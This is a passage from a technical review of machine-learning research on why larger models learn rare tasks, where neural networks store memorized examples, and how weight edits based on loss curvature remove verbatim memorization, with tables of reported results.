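Samples of ordinary activity can still miss a use that occurs once in a million inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises this problem for Cammarata and Tigges's work and asks which texts their results depend on. The post proposes repeating the tests on nonsense text, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and tokens known to cause strange behaviour. Until someone does this, the evidence for clean neurons is much stronger for common inputs than for rare ones.

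Other critics doubt the wider conclusions. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. That doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90 percent, because we can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

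In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a well-trained model to compress features by overlapping their directions in the residual stream (the shared list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to), but not in its neurons. Overlap in both places would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Compression is also needed much more in the residual stream.

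A rare feature may not have its own direction even if it has its own neuron. On each token, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons to stay within inneratom-ai's loss limit, and they all add to a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions. Their output directions therefore cannot all be at right angles to each other. Some of this overlap is harmless, because many neurons may add to the same concept.

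## Why do larger models learn rarer tasks?

Larger language models can do some rare tasks that smaller ones never learn from the same data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Training assigns a network's limited dimensions to the features that lower its average loss the most, and in a small network the common tasks use up all the dimensions. A small network also forgets what it learned from a rare example before the next one arrives.

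One might expect longer training to make up for small size. A standard formula for a language model's loss suggests that it can't do so completely:

loss = L₀ + A/Pᵅ + B/Tᵝ

P is the number of weights, T is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. More data shrinks only the last term. Because α is about 0.46, a model with a tenth of the weights has a middle term nearly three times as large, however long it trains. The formula comes from finite training runs and may not hold in the limit, so Huang and colleagues use it only as a reason to ask what smaller models fail to learn.

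### Which features get a dimension

The test case is a mixture of regression tasks, in which a network predicts some numbers from others. Each task depends on its own features, which are at right angles to those of every other task. The network compresses the input to N numbers, where N is its width, and each task has its own output layer that takes these shared numbers as input. Because the network is linear, it cannot filter out interference as a ReLU can, so the best solution gives each feature either a whole dimension or none.

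Which features get one depends on their utility:

utility = frequency of the task × the feature's share of the task

A feature's share is how much of the variation in a task's correct answers comes from that feature. Leaving the feature out adds its share to the task's error, and the loss weights that error by the task's frequency, so the loss is lowest when the network keeps the N features with the highest utility.

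Suppose a common task makes up 90 percent of the data and a rare one 10 percent. Each has four features, with shares of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent. The common task's features have utilities of 0.54, 0.225, 0.09 and 0.045, and the rare task's have 0.06, 0.025, 0.01 and 0.005. As the network gets wider, it adds features in this order:

| Width | Feature added | Common task left unexplained | Rare task left unexplained |
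|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, 60% share | 40% | 100% |
| 2 | Common task, 25% share | 15% | 100% |
| 3 | Common task, 10% share | 5% | 100% |
| 4 | Rare task, 60% share | 5% | 40% |
| 5 | Common task, 5% share | 0% | 40% |
| 6 | Rare task, 25% share | 0% | 15% |
| 7 | Rare task, 10% share | 0% | 5% |
| 8 | Rare task, 5% share | 0% | 0% |

A network of width 3 learns nothing about the rare task, although it could explain 95 percent of that task if it trained on nothing else. More data in the same proportions doesn't help, because the ranking stays the same. The task's complexity also matters, because if the rare task depended equally on four features, each would have a utility of 0.025, and the network would need a width of 5 to start learning it.

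In experiments with 32 tasks, the networks closely matched these predictions. Huang and colleagues extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million, but the networks still did not improve on the tasks they had failed to fit. When the tasks also differed in complexity, frequency alone no longer predicted the order in which networks learned them, but utility did.

Language models can show a similar cutoff. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies mixed with web text. A model with 410 million weights recalled almost none of the biographical facts when biographies made up 30 percent of the mixture, but about 80 percent of the facts when they made up 40 percent. With biographies at 20 percent of the mixture, a model with 70 million weights still recalled almost none of the facts after seeing each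 biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues attribute the cutoff to the same kind of competition for capacity. The smaller model's mixture contained 320,000 biographies, so each one was rare even though biographies as a group were common. Randomly removing some made the rest more frequent, and models then memorized more biographies in total.

### Forgetting between exposures

The utility rule describes the best solution, but training still has to reach it. Examples of a rare task appear far apart in training, and each update for a common task in between can undo what the network learned from them.

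Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron and two tasks that each need one direction. Let θ be the angle between the neuron's direction and the one that the common task needs. A rare example turns the neuron slightly towards the rare task, which increases θ, and each common example turns it back. If θ is small, then after G common updates

θ_G ≈ θ₀e^(−2ηG)

where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, about 14 percent of the turn remains after 100 common updates, and about 0.005 percent after 500.

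In a wider network, other dimensions can handle the common tasks. Once they do, those tasks produce only weak updates, because a gradient depends on the errors that remain. The exact limit is

size of the common-task gradient ≤ 2√(λδ)

where λ is the utility of the most useful common feature and δ is the total utility of what the network has not yet learned about the common tasks. When δ falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, the limit falls to a tenth. The rare task's features can then build up over many exposures with little to erase them.

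For a rare feature to stay, its utility must be higher than that of the least useful common feature in the network. To see why, start with a network that has learned only common features and turn the dimension of the least useful one by an angle θ towards the rare feature. The loss changes by

(utility of the common feature − utility of the rare feature) × sin²θ

In the example above, a network of width 3 would replace a common feature worth 0.09 with a rare one worth 0.06. This would raise the loss by up to 0.03, so training reverses the change. At width 4, the least useful common feature is worth only 0.045, so the same replacement lowers the loss by up to 0.015. The network can therefore learn the rare feature without an empty dimension, as long as the feature it replaces is worth less.

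To separate forgetting from frequency, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then presented the missing examples in a single batch. The task's overall frequency, and so its utility, stayed the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each burst and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks kept enough for the next burst to add to. Longer gaps reduced learning at every width, but much more in narrow networks. The utility rule alone can't explain this difference.

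### Rare tasks in language model training

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters (weights), on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two tasks that the text was unlikely to contain. For these tasks, they chose 100 random tokens and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, each example had two of these tokens followed by a third that showed whether the first had the lower value. In the example "address analyze pony", "pony" meant "true". In the modular-addition task, the third token was the one whose value equalled the sum of the first two tokens' values, minus 100 if the sum was 100 or more.

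Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and half of them never appeared in training. A model could reliably get the unseen examples right only by learning something about the hidden values. The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from 7.8 in a thousand to 2.4 in a hundred million, or roughly from a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest rate, a full run of about 50,000 batches contained about 5,000 examples, so each training example appeared once on average.

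Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones and did better on unseen examples. On modular addition, only the larger models at the higher frequencies showed grokking, a delayed shift from memorizing the training examples to applying the rule.

Part of this advantage came from faster learning. When comparison examples appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models with the same loss on ordinary text also had about the same loss on the task, whatever their size. At one example per batch, the smaller models fell behind one by one as their task loss levelled off, while the larger models kept improving. This is the best evidence in the study that size does more than speed up learning.

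The spacing of examples also affected the task loss. The researchers inserted either one comparison example in every batch or N examples at once every N batches, where N was 10, 20, 50 or 100. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long gaps led to a higher loss at the same overall frequency. With 100 examples every 100 batches, larger models retained more of what they learned than smaller ones.

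Huang and colleagues looked for interference directly by comparing gradients in a set of first-layer neurons important for the task. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles. In the 20-million-parameter model, the gradient from ordinary text had an average similarity of 0.10 with the direction that would improve the comparison task, and the similarity varied widely from batch to batch. The researchers attribute this overlap to chance. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was below 0.0001.

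This shows less overlap in the larger model, but it doesn't confirm the explanation from the regression tasks. That explanation depends on common-task gradients becoming weak, and cosine similarity measures only their direction. Random directions also tend to overlap less in a space with more dimensions, so part of the difference could come from model size alone.

The study's authors acknowledge other limits. It did not cover models above 4 billion parameters, or small models trained for unusually long. The inserted tasks were about as frequent as tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, so the results might differ for much rarer tasks. Larger models may also represent more complex solutions and learn more from each example, and the authors present their account as an addition to these explanations. They also suggest that showing a model more examples of a task may be cheaper than making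 it larger.

### How long one exposure lasts

Training on a single document has a measurable effect on a language model, but most of it fades. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, replacing a small part of the text with new documents. They compared the result with the official model, which was trained on the original text. To measure how much of the effect remained, they took the difference in how well the two models predicted a document, relative to the difference for a similar document that neither had trained on.

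| Updates since the exposure | Share of the peak effect that remained |
|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 68% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 39% |
| 12,000 to 16,000 | 19% |

These shares are upper limits because the first measurement came, on average, about 500 updates after the exposure, when some of the effect had probably already faded.

This forgetting was not apparent from the finished model alone, because early and late documents had left about equally strong traces in it. The learning rate fell steadily during the run, so early documents initially had about four times as much effect as late ones, but they then lost about four-fifths of it. Under other conditions, the larger initial effect and the later forgetting need not cancel out. In *Hubble* (2025), models trained on certain passages only early in the run had memorized them less well by the end than models trained on them only late. Even the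 memorization of passages that appeared 256 times began to fade once the repetitions stopped.

Repeated exposures can still add up. Banaei and colleagues found that 32 exposures to a scientific paper, spread across different batches, had about 31 times the effect of one. This fits the idea that a large enough model builds on what it retains. But they tested only one model size, so their results can't show whether smaller models forget faster.

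### Rare tokens come late

A language model's average loss can fall smoothly during training even when the model learns different tokens at different times. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in particular contexts while a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a token typically stayed near one level, dropped over a fairly short period and then stayed near a lower level. Adding up these drops closely reproduced the smooth average curve. When the losses on many tokens drop at different times, no single drop is noticeable in the average.

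The model learned rare tokens substantially later than common ones. It also learned tokens later when it could predict them only from a long stretch of earlier text, and it learned code later than books and general web pages. Rarity is therefore not the only cause of late learning, and rare tokens may also be harder in other ways. The timing was not random, because the same token was learned at a similar point in runs with different random seeds.

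Wang and colleagues found that, across 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion weights, many tokens became predictable only above a certain model size. This agrees with the OLMo results, but each model trained on only 10 billion tokens, so some of the smaller ones might have learned to predict these tokens with more data.

Many abrupt steps can produce a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a mathematical model where the amount of data needed to detect a feature is proportional to one over the square of its strength. Strength means how much a feature affects the answer, not how often it appears. A feature with a tenth of the strength needs a hundred times as much data. Each feature has a sharp threshold, but the total error falls smoothly when there are many features of gradually decreasing strength.

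Superposition might change the order of learning. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a small network. When each feature had its own dimension, the network learned features one after another, and a feature that was ten times rarer took ten times as long to learn. When they compressed the features into fewer dimensions, the network learned common and rare features in parallel. The compression was random and fixed, whereas a language model learns its own directions. Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that language models still learn common material first, but the regression network that Huang and colleagues analysed has no superposition, so it may exaggerate how strictly features take up capacity one after another.

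### Where spare capacity comes from

Experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) suggest that networks don't reserve space for rare material, because long training on common material can use that space up. The researchers trained small models mainly on English, then on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model that had seen 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight had to give up some of its English to improve its Spanish.

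Longer training on ordinary text had evidently used up the spare capacity that the first model still had. Among models with the same loss before the switch to Spanish, larger ones forgot less. But without the penalty, even models with spare capacity lost some of what they had learned, and in another experiment the penalty made more difference than model size.

A network learns rare material with the capacity left over after it has learned more useful things, and later training can reuse that capacity for other things. A larger network has more left over, but none of these experiments shows that gradient descent reserves capacity for inputs that have yet to appear. Marek and colleagues report that developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. Such models should have the least capacity for rare tasks, but Huang and colleagues did not test them.

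## Is a memorized example held by a few neurons or spread through the network?

A memorized example usually depends on weights in many layers, but removing a few neurons is often enough to make the network lose it. Researchers have used these two facts to argue for opposite answers. They have also studied different kinds of memorized data, from wrong labels on photographs to passages that language models repeat word for word.

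The older view was that memorization happens mostly in the later layers and barely affects the early ones. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) reached this conclusion in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* by analysing the geometry of each layer's activations. When they reset the last few layers to their weights from earlier in training, accuracy on new data recovered.

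### Testing one layer at a time

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this view on image classifiers in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They changed 10 percent of the labels on small images to a random wrong class, then trained three network designs on them. A network can fit these wrong labels only by memorizing them.

They first measured each layer's gradient from the mislabelled images and its gradient from all the others, a method they call gradient accounting. In every layer, the mislabelled tenth of the data contributed about as much as the other nine tenths together. The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 in all layers for most of the time the network was memorizing.

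Maini and colleagues take this to mean that learning the wrong labels works against learning the right ones. But some of the opposition follows from arithmetic, because when the total gradient is close to zero and the data is split in two, the gradients from the two parts must be about equal and opposite. The measurement shows that memorization changes every layer, but it doesn't show which layers the network needs to recall a wrong label.

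Layer rewinding tests whether a layer holds memorized examples by replacing it, in the finished network, with a copy saved earlier in training. In one experiment, the networks gave fewer than 20 percent of the mislabelled images their assigned labels until the 30th pass through the data. Yet replacing a single layer with a copy from before that point usually had little effect on how often the finished network gave those labels, even when the layer was one of the last. The layers that did matter varied between network designs and tended to matter for correctly labelled images too.

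This is consistent with the recovery that Stephenson and colleagues saw, because they rewound several layers together. A network can work without any one layer's contribution and still fail when it loses several.

In the third experiment, the researchers reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on correctly labelled images only, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. Since the layer was retrained without those images, the other layers must have held enough information to identify them and produce the wrong labels.

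Retraining is informative about where the wrong labels were stored only if those labels return. If they don't, retraining may have found a different solution. When one layer of a handwritten-digit network was retrained, for example, accuracy on the mislabelled images reached over 70 percent but ended below 10 percent.

Maini and colleagues repeated these experiments on atypical images with their original labels, which are closer to the singletons of the long-tail theory. When they retrained any layer on typical images alone, the network still classified all the atypical ones correctly. Feldman and Zhang's failed shortcut of retraining only the last layer had also pointed to memorization in earlier layers.

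### About five neurons

In the same study, the researchers then looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would change a network's predicted label for one image. A search program picked the neuron whose removal would most increase the loss on that image while barely affecting the loss on a random batch of other images. It set that neuron's output to zero and repeated the process until the label changed. In convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image, it zeroed a whole filter's output at a time. The researchers also added noise to the image and averaged the predictions, so that the search could not succeed by exploiting a tiny quirk of the input.

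Changing the prediction for a mislabelled image took an average of 5.1 neuron removals, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. More than 90 percent of the mislabelled images needed fewer than 10. After the removals, accuracy on the rest of the training set was about 10 percent higher when the target image was mislabelled than when it was correctly labelled. The removed neurons were scattered over many layers, in much the same pattern for both kinds of image.

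Removing about five neurons is enough to undo a memorized wrong label, but that number may only measure how narrowly the label wins, not how many neurons store it. Suppose 100 neurons each add 1 point to the score for a wrong label, while general features give the correct label 95 points. Removing any 6 of the 100 makes the correct label win, although all 100 contributed to the memory. If the label of a correctly labelled image also scores 100 but its closest rival has 84, changing the prediction takes 17 removals. General features usually favour an image's true class, so we should expect wrong labels to win narrowly.

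The smaller damage to other images is better evidence for specialized neurons, but it isn't strong. Removing 5 neurons should do less harm than removing 16, and the search already avoided neurons that mattered for other images. Maini and colleagues also found a way to force memorization into neurons chosen in advance, but that doesn't show where ordinary training stores a memorized example.

### Breaking a memory and storing it

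Removing part of a network can stop one input from retrieving a memorized example while other inputs still retrieve it. *Finding DoRI* (2025) studies diffusion models, which generate images, and searches for unusual inputs that make a model produce a memorized training image. Different inputs that produced the same image led to very different activations in every type of layer checked. So if someone prunes the neurons that are active for the original prompt, another input may still produce the image.

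*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) defends the opposite view. An attention layer has several heads, each of which determines where to draw information from. The heads its method selects contain 61 percent of the "memorization neurons" found by an earlier method, and 77 percent of those in the first four layers. But both methods start from a particular prompt, so their agreement is good evidence about the route from that prompt to the image and much weaker evidence about other routes.

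A network can also memorize examples through small changes to neurons that it also uses for general computation. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports this for language models trained on reasoning problems with some wrong answers. The models reused their general method and added exceptions to it, and the activation patterns of the neurons involved changed little during memorization. When the researchers set those neurons back to their earlier activations, the models largely stopped giving the memorized wrong answers, and their accuracy on new problems returned to 100 percent.

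### Text that a model repeats word for word

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argue that verbatim memorization has no separate mechanism. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and many saved checkpoints. They trained two copies of one checkpoint on almost identical data, except that one copy was also trained on new 256-token passages at regular intervals. Any difference between the copies therefore had to come from those passages.

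They point out that the texts language models memorize are "neither long-tail nor noisy". A model generally has to see a passage many times before it can repeat it. After one exposure, a model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced at most about 12 tokens on average, even with batches an eighth of the normal size, which give each passage more influence. They also checked passages that the model seemed to have memorized from very few appearances. All of these followed a template, continued an obvious pattern, combined common phrases, or had near-copies elsewhere in the data.

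Evidence about where verbatim text sits is therefore mostly evidence about repeated text, and may not apply to the singletons in Feldman's theory.

Huang and colleagues studied how a model recalls a passage by replacing the model's internal state at one token of the prompt with the state from unrelated text, then checking whether the next memorized token changed. Many tokens did not depend on the prompt. A closing bracket, for instance, depended on the opening bracket before it. No single state contained the whole passage. The model seemed to have memorized some of the tokens and to predict the rest as it would in any other text. That would explain why better language models memorize longer passages and why most of the models tested memorized ordinary sentences better than shuffled ones.

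They then copied internal states from the model that had seen the passages into the one that had not. With the final layer's state, the second model produced the next memorized token 85 percent of the time. Copying a state almost never made it produce four memorized tokens in a row. They also fed a copied state into a layer of the second model and let that layer do its own calculation. In most layers, this worked more than half as well as copying the layer's finished output, although the layer had never been trained on the passage.

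In a few early layers, however, the figure was only about 30 percent, and the researchers think these layers probably do store memorized information. Their results support the idea that memorization overlaps heavily with ordinary language processing, but not that it is spread evenly through the network. Most of this detailed work used a model with only 160 million weights.

Huang and colleagues also tested three methods for removing memorized passages from another small model. After two of them, the model still reproduced 22 percent of the passages in full when given the original prompts. Moving the start or end of a prompt, or swapping one word for a similar one, raised this share to 56 percent. Some of the increase comes from making about a thousand attempts per passage, but the passages were still stored in the model, as with the images in *Finding DoRI*.

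### Early layers, late layers and single heads

Studies of Pythia disagree about which layers matter most. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked at how training writes a passage into the weights. They split the effect of an update on a passage's loss into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of the update × alignment)

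Sensitivity is how strongly the passage's loss changes when the weights change. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the update and the direction that would improve the model's prediction of the passage. The researchers calculated both factors for simulated updates at saved checkpoints, and separately for each layer.

"Recited" passages are memorized passages that appear more than five times in the training data, while "recollected" ones appear at most five times. In the model with a billion weights, the alignment between a passage and an update from it was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected passages, and 0.18 for passages the model had not memorized. Both sensitivity and alignment were highest in the early layers.

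Updates from other training data tended to undo the memorization of recited passages, again mostly in the early layers, but on average had almost no effect on recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited text needs repetition because other updates keep weakening the model's memory of it, while recollected text is stored in weight directions that training on other data doesn't change. That would be a form of dedicated capacity for rare text. But they counted only exact copies of each continuation. If some recollected passages follow common templates or have near-copies, as Huang and colleagues found, other training data may be maintaining them too.

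The researchers next set the most influential weights to zero. Removing about 2 in every 100,000 weights stopped the billion-weight model from reproducing any of the memorized passages, with little effect on other text. In another test, removing a single attention head in the first layer left the model able to reproduce only 6 of 64 passages, but it also hurt the model's predictions on other text, raising the loss by about 0.25. They found no such head in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

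One head in the first layer is unlikely to contain all those passages. It more likely supplies something that later layers need for exact recall. The researchers also chose the weights using the same 64 passages they later tested, and reported no tests with altered prompts.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, suggest that earlier studies disagreed because they mixed two kinds of memorized text. A model can largely guess some passages from the prompt, because they repeat something or follow a strict format, but it has to recall the others. The researchers trained image-recognition networks to sort passages by the pattern of attention between tokens in larger Pythia models. The networks scored at least 89 out of 100 on each of three groups: guessed, recalled and non-memorized text. Under an older scheme with a separate group for rarely repeated text, the lowest group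 score was 65.

The early layers were most distinctive for guessed passages, and the last layers for recalled ones. In those last layers, the model attended mainly to the few tokens just before the one it was predicting when it recalled a passage. Dentan and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier study traced memorization to an attention head in the early layers, since 54 percent of that study's passages were computer code. Another study reduced memorization by switching off attention in the last layers.

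This can't be the whole explanation, because Eichin and colleagues filtered out code and repetitive text and still found that the early layers mattered most. The two studies also measure different things. Attention patterns in the last layers can differ between recalled text and other text even if the weights that make recall possible are in the early layers. Dentan and colleagues looked only at attention and did not remove anything to test whether the patterns they found cause recall.

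Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, removed attention heads one at a time from models in six families. The layers whose heads mattered most for memorized text were similar within a family but differed between families. A finding about Pythia's early layers may therefore be partly specific to Pythia.

Passages of the same kind of text, such as code or legal documents, relied on many of the same heads, while passages of different kinds shared far fewer. In the largest OLMo 3 model, 1.4 percent of heads ranked in the top fifth for every kind of text, but in the largest Pythia model no head did. Chen and colleagues think such shared heads may serve memorization itself, but the model could equally need these heads for all text, memorized or not.

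### Removing more than half the heads

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed heads that a model did not need for a standard language test. GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, lost 729 of its 1,200 heads:

| GPT-2 XL | Heads left | Perplexity on the test (lower is better) | Memorized passages it could still reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 1,200 | 10.1 | 5,540 |
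| Without the unneeded heads | 471 | 9.2 | 473 |
| Without the same number of random heads | 471 | 146.8 | 330 |

Choosing the heads with a different language test gave a different set, and removing that set also cut the number of passages the model could reproduce by about 80 percent. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorization is spread across the attention heads.

The result is also less striking because exact recall is fragile. To pass this test, a model has to produce 32 correct tokens in a row. If its chance of getting each token right falls from 100 to 95 percent, its chance of completing the passage falls to about 19 percent. On memorized text, pruning roughly halved the margin between the model's first- and second-ranked tokens. A moderate loss of confidence can therefore remove most exact copies while much of the information stays in the model, and the researchers say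 that other ways of prompting or sampling might still recover it.

Removing random heads stopped exact recall about as well, but it also ruined the model's ordinary predictions. Evidently, many kinds of damage can stop exact recall, which is a reason to doubt that any single successful removal, even of one head or a tiny fraction of the weights, proves where a passage is stored.

### Neurons for rare tokens

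Two studies looked for neurons that handle rare tokens in general, rather than particular examples. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) held each neuron in the last feedforward layer at its average activation and measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, 1.7 percent of the neurons had an unusually large effect. This group formed gradually during training, and its neurons tended to be active together.

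In their follow-up paper, *Distributed Specialization* (2025), Liu, Wang and Li studied more models and asked whether these neurons form a separate module. They found an especially influential group, again about 1 percent of the layer, for rare tokens but not for common ones. No attention heads seemed to serve these neurons specifically. Removing one head changed the neurons' activations only slightly, whether they chose it for its influence or at random, while removing all the heads in a layer had a large effect. They concluded that networks specialize for rare tokens without building a separate module.

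The evidence on attention is reasonably good, but the evidence against clusters is weak. Liu and colleagues measured how far the neurons divide into groups with related activity. In all five models, the score was higher for the rare-token neurons (0.27 to 0.39) than for random ones (0.15 to 0.19), though the difference was statistically significant in only one. They treat the pattern as inconsistent, but the difference was in the same direction every time, so it does little to show that there are no clusters.

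It's also unclear whether these neurons store anything about particular tokens. The measure counts any change in loss, up or down, and the first study found neurons that suppress rare tokens as well as neurons that promote them. A neuron that makes all rare tokens less likely would have a large effect without holding information about any one of them. The second study left out the very rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently, so its "rare" tokens are ones that a model has seen more than once or twice.

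### Why the findings disagree

Maini's and Huang's results differ in large part because they involve different kinds of memorization. A wrong label takes only a few bits to store and contradicts what the network's general features predict, so a small change can remove it and even improve the network's answers. A memorized passage contains many tokens, most of which a good language model would assign fairly high probability anyway, so recalling it will share more with ordinary processing.

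The choice of test explains more of the disagreement among the Pythia studies, which all concern verbatim text. Gradients show where training changes the weights, attention patterns show how processing differs between kinds of text, and removing parts of the network shows which parts one form of recall needs. These tests can point to different layers in the same model and all be right. Retraining a layer without the memorized examples, as Maini and colleagues did, tests more directly whether the rest of the network already holds the information, but none of the language-model studies did this.

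The best evidence on rare examples still comes from retraining image classifiers on typical images, which suggests that no single layer is essential. The closest equivalent in language models is the recollected passages in Pythia, some of which may not be rare.

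## Can the weights that serve rare inputs be separated from the rest?

Researchers can partly separate the weights that serve rare inputs from those that serve common ones. Editing a trained model can remove most of its verbatim memorization, but it also damages arithmetic and the recall of obscure facts. Training a model so that rare material collects in a known part of the network has done little harm to general performance in small tests, but the developer has to either know which examples belong together or add many extra weights.

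### Why memorization looks flat on average

Studies of loss curvature seem to disagree about where memorized material is. Studies of single examples found that the loss on a memorized example rises sharply when certain weights change. But *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) averaged curvature over a large sample of text and found memorized material mainly in the flat directions, where changing the weights has little effect on the average loss.

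Both findings can be true because the loss on each memorized example curves sharply along a different weight direction. Suppose the curvature along one direction is 100 for a single example and zero for 999 others, for an average of 0.1. Along another direction, the curvature is 1 for all 1,000 examples. The first direction is 100 times sharper than the second for that single example, but ten times flatter on average.

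Measuring curvature exactly would require a table with an entry for every pair of weights. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights has a trillion such pairs. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two tables of a million entries each for a matrix of that size:

A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]

Here a is the list of activations going into the matrix, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. A shows which input patterns are strong, and G shows which changes in the output affect the loss. Each table breaks down into perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), and the eigenvalue of each direction is its average squared strength.

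Take an input direction v and an output direction u. A small change to the weights that makes the matrix respond to v by writing u changes the loss in proportion to (u · g)(v · a). It therefore matters only on inputs that contain v and whose loss depends on u. K-FAC estimates the average curvature of this pair as

E[(u · g)²] × E[(v · a)²] = λμ

where λ and μ are the two eigenvalues. Ranking all pairs by this product puts the widely used weight directions at the top.

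K-FAC approximates the average of a product by multiplying two averages. If v and u each have a strength of 1 on the same one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, the exact value is 0.001, but K-FAC gives 0.000001. The approximation therefore makes directions that serve one rare combination look even flatter than they are.

To edit a matrix, Merullo and colleagues rewrite it as a sum of these pairs, keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they reach a set share of the total, and delete the rest. For the language model OLMo-2 7B, they kept 60 percent of the curvature in two feedforward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They ranked the pairs using about 20 million tokens of text, without a list of memorized passages, but they did use such passages to choose the layers.

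Measurements taken before any deletion showed that memorized passages activated the flattest half of the ranked input directions in layer 22 about 23 percent more strongly than other text did. Other text activated the sharpest tenth 26 percent more strongly than memorized passages did. So both kinds of text use the same directions, in somewhat different proportions.

### How much memorization the edit removes

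The researchers tested exact recitation on training passages, where the model had to produce 48 correct tokens in a row, and on famous quotations, where it had to produce the last eight. They compared their edit with two others. One uses no data and deletes the parts of a matrix with the smallest singular values, which amplify their input least. The other, BalancedSubnet, uses a list of memorized passages to learn which individual weights to switch off.

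| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The result for quotations is more impressive. A model that got each token right 93 percent of the time would fail on most 48-token passages but still complete 56 percent of the eight-token quotations. Completion of the quotations fell to 16 percent, so the edit did more than introduce occasional errors.

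BalancedSubnet left most of the quotations intact, probably because they were not on the list of texts it was given to remove. This suggests that different memorized texts depend partly on different weights. The curvature edit deletes a whole class of weight directions, so it also removes text that nobody listed.

The singular-value edit did almost as well as the curvature edit on this model, so the text results don't show that curvature is needed to find memorization. The evidence for curvature is stronger on a smaller model with a billion weights, which still recited 28 percent of the quotations after the curvature edit and 40 percent after the singular-value edit.

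The curvature edit works even better on images. Merullo and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet with random labels on 10 percent of the pictures. The edit cut the share of those pictures to which the classifier gave the random label from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, and raised the share to which it gave the true label from 10.5 to 66.5 percent. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. The singular-value edit removed as many random labels, but it recovered fewer true ones (58.9 percent) and raised accuracy on new pictures to only 67.8 percent.

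The network had evidently retained most of the information needed to recognize the mislabelled pictures. But deleting wrong labels should improve a classifier, while deleting correct labels for rare examples may not.

### What else the edit removes

The edit also affected abilities that involve no recitation, to very different degrees:

| Ability of OLMo-2 7B | Share of the original score that remained |
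|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its score on counting objects fell from 62 to 40 percent, while its score on true-or-false logic expressions rose from 76 to 81 percent. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic may have suffered because the model had memorized many individual sums, or because it calculates with precise mechanisms that few other inputs use. In either case, the weights involved would look flat when averaged over inputs.

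Accuracy fell more for rarer facts. It barely changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent of its original value for the rarest, a company's chief executive. The ranking of relations is only a rough guide to their frequency, because it came from an older OLMo model with different training data and reflected how clearly that model represented each relation.

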